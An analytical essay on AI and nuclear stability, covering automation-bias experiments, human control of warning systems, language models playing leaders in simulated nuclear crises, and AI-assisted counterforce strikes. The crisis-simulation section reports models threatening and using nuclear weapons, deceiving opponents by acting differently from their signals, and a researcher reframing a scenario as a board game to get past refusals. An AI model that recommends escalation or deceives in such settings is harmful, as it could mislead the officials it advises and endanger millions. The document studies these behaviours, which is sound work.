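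*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The 9,000 participants, adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten more aircraft from partly hidden pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch to it.

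People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this.

Their evidence for this is only suggestive. The percentages include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI, not mistakes. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

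Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group in 9 percent. The estimated rates are about 8 percent and 18 percent when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

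The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Both groups failed to switch to it in about 45 percent of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets' training may have made them better at resisting bad advice, but the study cannot show that it did, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public.

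Neither experiment put anyone in a situation like Petrov's. Officers at a warning centre work in teams, know their equipment and have more than ten seconds, all of which should help them. They also face far more stress, and a mistake could kill millions. The experiments also did not test whether people miss things that the machine fails to flag. Horowitz cites an older study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid.

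### Why trust changes over time

Horowitz expects people's trust in a new technology to go through three stages. At first they overestimate how well it works, and automation bias is most likely. Failures then make them too sceptical, and a "trust gap" opens because the technology improves faster than their opinion of it. With enough experience they reach calibration, where their trust about matches the technology's reliability.

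The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might put an algorithm into its warning system while the algorithm still has serious flaws, and cut the number of watch officers because the algorithm seems so good. In the second stage, officers might ignore a system that could have shown them an alarm was false. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Soldiers surveyed about a decade ago likewise preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

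Under this model, optimists and pessimists about AI could both be right at different times. But it is still a theory, and Horowitz acknowledges that people and organisations will move through the stages at different speeds. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype.

Officers at a missile-warning centre may find it especially hard to judge how much to trust an AI system. They can learn how often it gives false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot learn how often it would miss one. Engineers also keep changing AI systems, so experience with last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's.

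A warning system's good record can make its users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a warning system worked perfectly for ten years, its users might stop checking it. For this reason, Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks.

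### Whether speed takes time away or gives it back

Missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if fired from a nearby submarine or between neighbours such as India and Pakistan. If officers need 8 of the 30 minutes to detect and assess a launch, and the forces need 5 to carry out an order, the leader has 17 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection and assessment to 3 minutes, the leader would have 22. Horowitz argues that time gained this way could reduce the pressure to decide hastily and allow more careful thinking.

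Even if AI speeds up warning systems, ground radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so a leader may still have to wait for them to confirm an attack. Faster detection also brings false alarms to her sooner. The extra minutes help if she uses them to wait for more evidence, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but not if her generals press her for a quicker decision because the alarm came earlier.

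AI could also reduce the time available for nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. A government might fear losing the war, or its leaders, before it could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Launch on warning leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false, and advance authorization increases the number of people who could act on a false alarm. Horowitz counters that nuclear war plans already allow for losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily change them.

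Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A cyberattack on a shared satellite, meant to win a conventional battle, could look like the first step of a nuclear attack. If AI helped carry out the cyberattack quickly, the victim would have less time to work out its purpose.

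Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Zatsepina agrees and argues that the optimistic scenarios depend on conditions that rarely exist, such as transparent algorithms and mutual trust. This is a good objection to the hope that AI will improve communication between rivals, but a weaker one to the case for faster detection, since a state can improve its own sensors without anyone else's trust. The benefit of faster detection depends mainly on whether governments use the extra time to think, and there is no evidence yet on whether they will.

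The 2026 war with Iran shows how far AI can speed up conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues, citing a March Bloomberg report, write that the American command in the region extensively used the Maven Smart System. The system, which grew out of Project Maven, combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Senior commanders reportedly got information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier use by an American army corps, 20 people with the system performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 Iraq war.

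This supports the claim that AI can make conventional war faster, but we can learn little from it about nuclear decisions. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the Americans were mostly choosing when to attack, not deciding within minutes whether a warning was real. The number of targets also doesn't show how many were mistakes. Still, a nuclear-armed government that fears a similar campaign could decide that it must react faster.

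### What human control guarantees

Since 2022, American policy has promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president with sole authority to launch can still be badly misled. But an analyst who approves a machine-written summary without reading the underlying reports would still meet this requirement.

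If 1,000 intelligence reports arrive during an hour of crisis and an AI system selects 20 for the president's staff, the only sign that the alarm is false may be in one of the other 980. The president can then make a careful decision and still get it wrong. She still controls the weapons, but the system has in effect kept her from concluding that the alarm is false.

An AI filter could mislead a warning officer even if it worked as designed. Zatsepina explains that Russia's idea of "strategic deterrence" covers a continuous mix of military and non-military pressure, in peace as well as in war. If Russia made a move as a warning, an American system built on Western assumptions might label it preparation for an attack. An officer who knew Russian doctrine might notice the mistake, but only if she saw the original evidence and not just the label.

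People also exercise control when they set the rules for a system. Early reports about Lavender, which Israel used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, humans were in control, but they made the most important decision before seeing any particular target. In a nuclear warning system, whoever sets the threshold for an alarm makes a similar decision, perhaps years before the crisis.

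Petrov had much fuller control. He understood the warning system, could check it against the radars, had a few minutes to wait, and was willing to tell his superiors that the system was wrong. The Soviet military later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log, which did little to encourage others to do the same. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can cause errors by ordering its staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, even if none of them would do so by choice.

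Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. He fears that leaders may otherwise not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Disclosure would be an improvement, but it would not give a president time to read the original reports. Her staff would have to decide before the crisis which evidence reaches her without AI processing, and practise using that evidence when it conflicts with the AI summary.

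## How language models behave in simulated crises

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises often threaten to use nuclear weapons, and in some games they use them. Both rates vary so much with the rules, goals and wording of the simulation that no single figure describes any model. No government is publicly known to let a language model make such decisions. Officials are more likely to ask one to draft options, and researchers have barely begun to test how those drafts affect people's decisions.

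### How a simulated crisis works

Researchers write a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and give the model a role in it, such as president or adviser. The model then picks an action from a menu or, in some designs, writes its own. Some studies stop after one decision. In others, a program works out the consequences and the players move again, sometimes for dozens of turns. To compare games, researchers usually score each action by severity, then average the scores or count how often a model exceeds a chosen threshold.

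Models can answer differently each time, so researchers should run each scenario more than once. To learn whether a model is more aggressive than people, they also have to put people through the same scenario. Testing people is slow and expensive, and most studies skip it.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, run invented nations. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Because the study included only one such model, this is weak evidence that the training made the others less aggressive.

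The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 national-security experts with several OpenAI models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed considerably when the scenario changed. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness if models are used to simulate human leaders. The scenario had no nuclear options, so the study cannot show whether experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

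### The King's College London tournament

The most detailed study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

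On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Each of the 30 possible actions had a point value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Between these were a return to pre-crisis positions (0), all-out conventional war (100) and a single battlefield nuclear strike (450). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the points.

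The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached different levels of the scale.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | Battlefield strike or higher (450+) | Threat against cities or higher (850+) | Attack on cities (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
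| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 points in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne describes the 95 percent as nuclear use, and reports such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated that description. King's College London instead announced that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios.

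The confusion comes partly from the scale, which puts threats against cities (850 and 950 points) above battlefield nuclear strikes (450). A count of everything from 450 up therefore includes both threats and actual nuclear use. Payne mentions three strategic threats whose effect was reduced under the rules because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The true share of games with nuclear use may be somewhat below 95 percent, though it was clearly high.

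Counting games rather than moves also makes nuclear use look more routine, because even a rare choice is likely to come up at least once in a long game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, finds from Payne's chart that no model chose actions of 450 points or more in over 11 percent of its moves.

The critic's main complaint is about accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just an announcement, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, never milder. Accidents happened in 86 percent of games and caused two of the three attacks on cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two cases and several battlefield strikes in the other. Gemini chose the third attack itself.

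The complaint is fair, and the 14 percent for GPT-5.2 in the table's last column should not count as willingness to destroy cities. But GPT-5.2 still does not look peaceful, because a player that orders several nuclear strikes has already taken most of the risk, and accidents also happen in real crises.

### Deception, deadlines and concessions

Payne argues that the models deceived each other without being told to. Claude's action matched its public signal on about 72 percent of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75 percent and Gemini's on 50 percent. When they didn't match, Claude more often did more than it had announced and GPT-5.2 more often did less. Claude's mild actions usually matched its signals, but 60 to 70 percent of its severe ones went further than it had signalled. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later.

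Sorting turns by the action Claude chose produces part of this pattern automatically. If Claude announced a nuclear strike but only sent a protest, the turn counts as mild, and if it announced a protest but launched a strike, the turn counts as severe. Even if mismatches between signals and actions were random, severe actions would tend to exceed their signals and mild actions to fall short of them.

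The models' written reasoning is better evidence of deception. In one case, Claude wrote that its opponent did not know an earlier escalation had been an accident, and that this might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. The models showed that they could deceive, but the game gave them strong reason to consider it. Payne had built it around the difference between signals and actions and asked the models about credibility on every turn.

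Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 most. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while the averages for Claude and Gemini barely changed. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on turn 19, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne suggests that training from human feedback had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a ban on it.

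The numbers are small, and if deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, Payne told both players that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, so the safest conclusion is that GPT-5.2's restraint in one setting was a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

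Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender, and no model used any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or on about 7 percent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but his rules explain much of it. Territory went to the side with the more severe action, so making a concession could only leave a side worse off than holding its position. Deaths in a nuclear war did not affect the score. The scoring also would not have rewarded a deal like the one that helped to end the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

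### One model in three games

GPT-5.2 took part in two other studies in 2026, which makes it possible to see how much the game matters.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese companies on 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. It made one decision per scenario and did not play against an opponent. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

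Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of an invented game. Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, its leaders expected it to win, and launching guaranteed victory with no possible retaliation.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | No deadline, rival can retaliate | Reached 450 points or more in 1 of 6 games |
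| Payne | Deadline, rival can retaliate | Reached 450 points or more in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, nothing to win | Chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers |
| Touchent | Last move, launching wins, no retaliation | Launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted different things and may have used different settings. Even so, a model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike in one study and almost always launches one in another does not have a fixed level of aggression.

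Other models' behavior also changed with the stakes. Answering in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of Touchent's runs when that was the only way to win, and never when it was level or ahead. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and none of the Japanese runs. The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent suspects this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on victims, but most of the models he tested showed no such difference between languages.

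None of these studies repeats Payne's tournament, so none can strictly confirm or refute its results. Jensen and colleagues' results support his finding that models differ from one another and threaten more readily than they strike. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 percent of escalation answers were nuclear threats and under 2 percent were nuclear use. These results do not support the idea that models resort to nuclear weapons in almost any crisis.

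In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found even less escalation at first. They let AI players write their own moves and set their own goals in a border dispute between nuclear powers. The players avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

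They suggest that the goals of the game may cause the escalation more than the character of the models does. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead attribute the escalation to the training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Much less has been written about accepting a defeat or ending a nuclear war early.

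Both explanations could be right. A model might learn from this literature that pressure wins crises, and act on that lesson mainly when someone tells it to win. The goals seem to me the better-supported explanation for the highest rates, since nuclear use was most common where the rules rewarded it. But League and Dawson ran each of their three versions only a few times and did not name the model. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they write their own moves.

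A fixed list of answers can also make a model look more hostile than it otherwise would. In the main test by Jensen and colleagues, models could only choose whether or not to cooperate with arms control agreements, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time. The researchers then gave all eight models a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. On escalation, they chose it in only 12 of 64 answers, mostly to combine the listed options or add conditions to them.

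Small changes to the instructions may also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt the game by Rivera and colleagues using one small model. They present two ways to control escalation: changing the prompt and the setting that determines how random the model's answers are. Designers could use these controls to make a system safer, but a careless change could make it more dangerous.

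### From a game to a government

A model may behave differently when a crisis is clearly simulated. Touchent presented his scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A government that asked the same question might also get a refusal, so his launch rates are weak evidence of the answer it would get.

The objection is weaker against Jensen and colleagues' study, which asked about real countries in the language of policy advice. The models almost never refused to answer, and they still recommended nuclear threats fairly often. They may have treated the questions as a test, but an official's request for options in a hypothetical crisis would look much the same.

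People also know when they are playing a game, and League and Dawson point out that wargames push human players towards action. It is therefore very important to compare models with human players. If experts playing Payne's game had used nuclear weapons in most rounds, his results would be better evidence about the rules than about AI. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not test any people.

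Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne is more hopeful that simulations can help test theories of deterrence, provided researchers first check them against known patterns of human behaviour. Past wars are hard to use for this check because accounts of them are in the models' training data, so a model that reproduces history may only be repeating those accounts. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no real case to compare with simulated ones.

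Simulated crises are most useful for testing claims about safety. If a developer says its model will never recommend a nuclear strike, one clear recommendation disproves the claim. Researchers can also use simulations to find out which of two models is more aggressive under the same conditions. Running a game more times gives a more precise measure of a model's behaviour in that game, but it cannot give the probability that the model would recommend a strike in a real crisis, because the stakes, information and instructions would be different.

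### Models that draft the options

Payne is concerned about language models giving advice, and says nobody proposes that they should make nuclear decisions. A president's staff might, for example, ask a model for three possible responses to a blockade. The model would then influence which responses the president saw, how they were described and which came first.

Inconsistent answers are a problem in simulated crises. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the same model might give very different advice if asked again.

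Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 percent of the time when asked about a particular crisis. If five offices ask it separately, the chance that at least one gets this recommendation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Staff might not pass the recommendation on, but it could still introduce an option they would not have raised themselves, along with a well-written argument for it. Asking the model many times and showing officials the full spread of answers would be a simple precaution.

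Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias because states have different nuclear doctrines. But if US analysts used such a model to predict North Korea's actions, it might make a nuclear threat seem likelier than it was, and there is no neutral standard to check the model against.

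Models could also improve the options officials consider. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, and *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues for using them to explore where escalation tends to get out of control. Kimball fears that a model's list would leave out creative responses, but models have proposed conditional deals on arms control, which suggests that they can produce such responses if the format allows it. Officials should therefore ask a model for proposals in its own words before asking it to choose from a list.

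There is very little evidence on how much a model's draft would change an official's decision. Jensen and colleagues leave the question to future research. The experiments on automation bias had people identify aircraft, not weigh policies. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Most participants probably cared less about the question than a minister does about war, and they had no colleagues to argue with the draft.

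A better test would put groups of experienced officials through the same simulated crisis and compare their decisions. Some groups would get options drafted by different models, and others would get options drafted by human staff. The test would have to use the system that a ministry plans to buy. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. Even an instruction that looks harmless can change a model's behavior. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent of the runs in which it was already winning, up from 40 percent without that instruction.

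## Whether AI could expose nuclear forces to a first strike

AI could undermine strategic stability by helping one state find and destroy another's nuclear weapons before the other state could fire them. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, "counterforce". A strike that disarmed a large nuclear power looks out of reach today and will probably remain very hard, because the attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere at once on the first try. Small arsenals are more vulnerable, and a government may act recklessly merely because it fears such a strike is possible.

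### The case that hiding and hardening no longer work

The argument is that AI could combine data from satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals quickly enough to find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Precise weapons would then destroy them, and missile defences would stop any surviving missiles fired in return. If both sides believed this was possible, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

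The best-known version of this argument predates ChatGPT. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and would now have about a 90 percent chance. If an attacker aimed one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 20 would survive. With two warheads per silo, about two would survive, assuming the warheads fail independently.

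That improvement came from better navigation and guidance, not from AI, and silo locations are already known. AI matters more for weapons that rely on concealment. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles, and a survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. Since then, as Lieber and Press point out, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster.

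Lieber and Press think powerful countries can still protect their nuclear forces, while weaker ones will struggle. They oppose further cuts in nuclear weapons because cuts leave an attacker with fewer targets while the conventional weapons that could hit them keep improving.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran, where AI helped them decide which to hit first, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But that number does not show how many launchers the system missed, and Iranian missiles still hit buildings in Bahrain. Missing a nuclear missile would be far worse for an attacker.

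### Hitting a launcher that moves

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile. To destroy one, an attacker has to detect, identify and track it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves away.

AI can search satellite images much faster than people, but it cannot find a launcher that no sensor has recorded. A satellite in low orbit can see a given place for only minutes on each pass, so continuous coverage requires a great many satellites.

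The base-rate problem that affects conflict forecasts also affects identification. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries of similar size. A program that recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the lorries for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 100 lorries. The attacker could hit everything flagged, but would need about twice as many weapons as for the launchers alone and would still miss one launcher.

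Horowitz stresses that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough, because it can move while the attacker passes on the information and the weapon is in flight. If that takes 15 minutes and the launcher drives at 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 km covers only about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover the whole circle, or fewer if the launcher has to stay on a few known roads.

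A weapon that received updates in flight would reduce the problem, provided neither the tracking nor the communications link failed. Drones could watch a launcher continuously, but over Russia or China they would have to survive air defences. The attacker would also have to track and hit every launcher at the same time, across a huge country whose army was trying to hide them. Horowitz thinks this would make most attackers hesitate, though he accepts that the danger will grow if batteries, communications and fast weapons improve sooner than experts expect.

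An attack in peacetime would avoid much of this difficulty. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons unless they raise their alert level. Bombers also sit on known airfields, so the attacker would mainly have to find the few submarines at sea. But a leader has little reason to start a nuclear war in peacetime. The temptation is greatest in a crisis, when the launchers are likely to have left their garrisons.

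### Finding submarines

Seawater absorbs most radio waves, including radar, so navies mainly find submarines by listening for them. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, the sea is noisy, and differences in temperature and saltiness bend sound in ways that are hard to predict. AI may help to pick out a submarine's faint signal in these conditions. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean, for example, aimed to build large ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people do.

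Submarines heading for the Atlantic may have to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where seabed sensors could detect them. Once through, they are harder to find. After a day, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 220 km of where it was last detected, an area of more than 150,000 square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 500 sensors if each could detect the submarine from 10 km away. After two days, it would take about 2,000.

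Underwater drones could follow a submarine instead, but Horowitz notes that they are small, have little power and would have to be quiet. They also cannot easily report what they find, since radio barely works under water and sound is slow and may give them away. He concludes that even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that better AI alone would not be enough.

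Submarines have been vulnerable before. Lieber and Press write that in some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were noisy, and secrets sold from the late 1960s by John Walker, a US Navy officer, helped Moscow learn how easily the Americans could follow them. It then built quieter ones. A state can therefore be exposed for years without knowing it, but it can also recover. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) includes a reply in which two critics say that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American submarines had become vulnerable.

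Missing even one submarine could ruin the attack. A Russian Borei-class boat carries 16 missiles, each with several warheads.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker has the same chance p of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is p¹⁰⁰. In the last two columns, the attacker also has a missile defence that stops half or nine-tenths of the missiles fired in return.

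| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Chance that nothing lands, defence stops 50% | Chance that nothing lands, defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

A first strike with a 95 percent success rate, which would be exceptional in most military operations, would almost certainly leave at least one launcher intact. At 99 percent, the chance of that would still be 63 percent.

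A small arsenal is much easier to destroy completely. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher has a 60 percent chance of destroying all 10. A state that feels exposed may therefore build more launchers. By the same formula, if the attacker's success rate against each launcher is 99 percent, going from 100 launchers to 300 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 5 percent.

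Failures may not be independent, because the same satellites, software and communications would guide every strike. Suppose that nine times out of ten the attacker's system works properly and destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 percent. One time in ten, it has a hidden flaw, perhaps a weakness to a new kind of decoy, and the probability falls to 60 percent. The average is still about 95 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is now 33 percent instead of 0.6 percent. The attacker also runs a one-in-ten risk that about 40 launchers survive. Simulations might never reveal the flaw, and nobody can rehearse the real attack.

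How reliable a first strike must be depends on how much retaliation the attacker would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter in a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation can be enough. This seems right for most leaders in most circumstances, since few political aims are worth losing a city, but it is less reassuring when a leader already expects to be attacked.

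### Whether defences could stop what survives

Missile defence makes the scheme viable, according to Pimpale, because the attacker's strike then doesn't have to destroy every missile. In the first row of the table, a defence that stops 90 percent of the surviving missiles raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 0.6 percent to 61 percent.

Current American missile defences are far too small for a war with Russia. By pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11 missiles, and would stop about 96 percent of those if the interceptors' failures were independent. They might not be, because a good decoy could fool all four. The essay describes a scenario in which, by the mid-2030s, AI cuts the cost of military research and production so much that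 a superpower could afford some 100,000 interceptors in space.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any defence could be nearly perfect. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably and that cheap decoys give a defender many more objects to track. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon sees Russia's underwater drone Poseidon as partly a response to American missile defence, and suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance.

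These countermeasures make a perfect defence look very unlikely, but some would be dangerous. A nuclear device hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to deter.

### How AI helps the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues more broadly against the idea of a transparent battlefield in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In a favourable review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) explains the book's two main arguments.

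One problem is deception. Sensor data may be wrong, or an enemy may have planted it. More data does not help an analyst who cannot tell which data to trust. She needs a theory about what to ignore, and she cannot get one from the unreliable data. AI can make this problem worse for the attacker. Geist and his colleague Marjory Blumenthal use the term "fog of war machines" for automated systems that plan deception. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, lists deepfakes, false signals and radar deception among these systems' methods.

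One of the tricks is to make the enemy's detection software mistake real signals for fakes. The software learns to spot the small statistical flaws that AI leaves in faked signals. In War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a state could add those flaws to its genuine radio traffic, which would also leave the enemy with no clean examples to train the software on.

Geist's other argument comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of launchers and decoys could produce the same sensor readings. Each new reading rules out some arrangements but must also be reconciled with all the other readings. In the worst case, the computing time grows faster than anyone can add computers, and the calculation would take too long to help someone plan a strike.

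Lin accepts the mathematics but notes that the proof covers the hardest possible cases, which a commander may never meet, and that approximate answers can take far less computing. An approximate answer is often enough in an ordinary battle but may not be in a disarming strike, where an answer that is 95 percent right would leave about five of 100 launchers intact. The defender also has every reason to make the problem as hard as possible. Still, the argument from deception seems more persuasive than the mathematical one, because it does not depend on the attacker facing the worst case.

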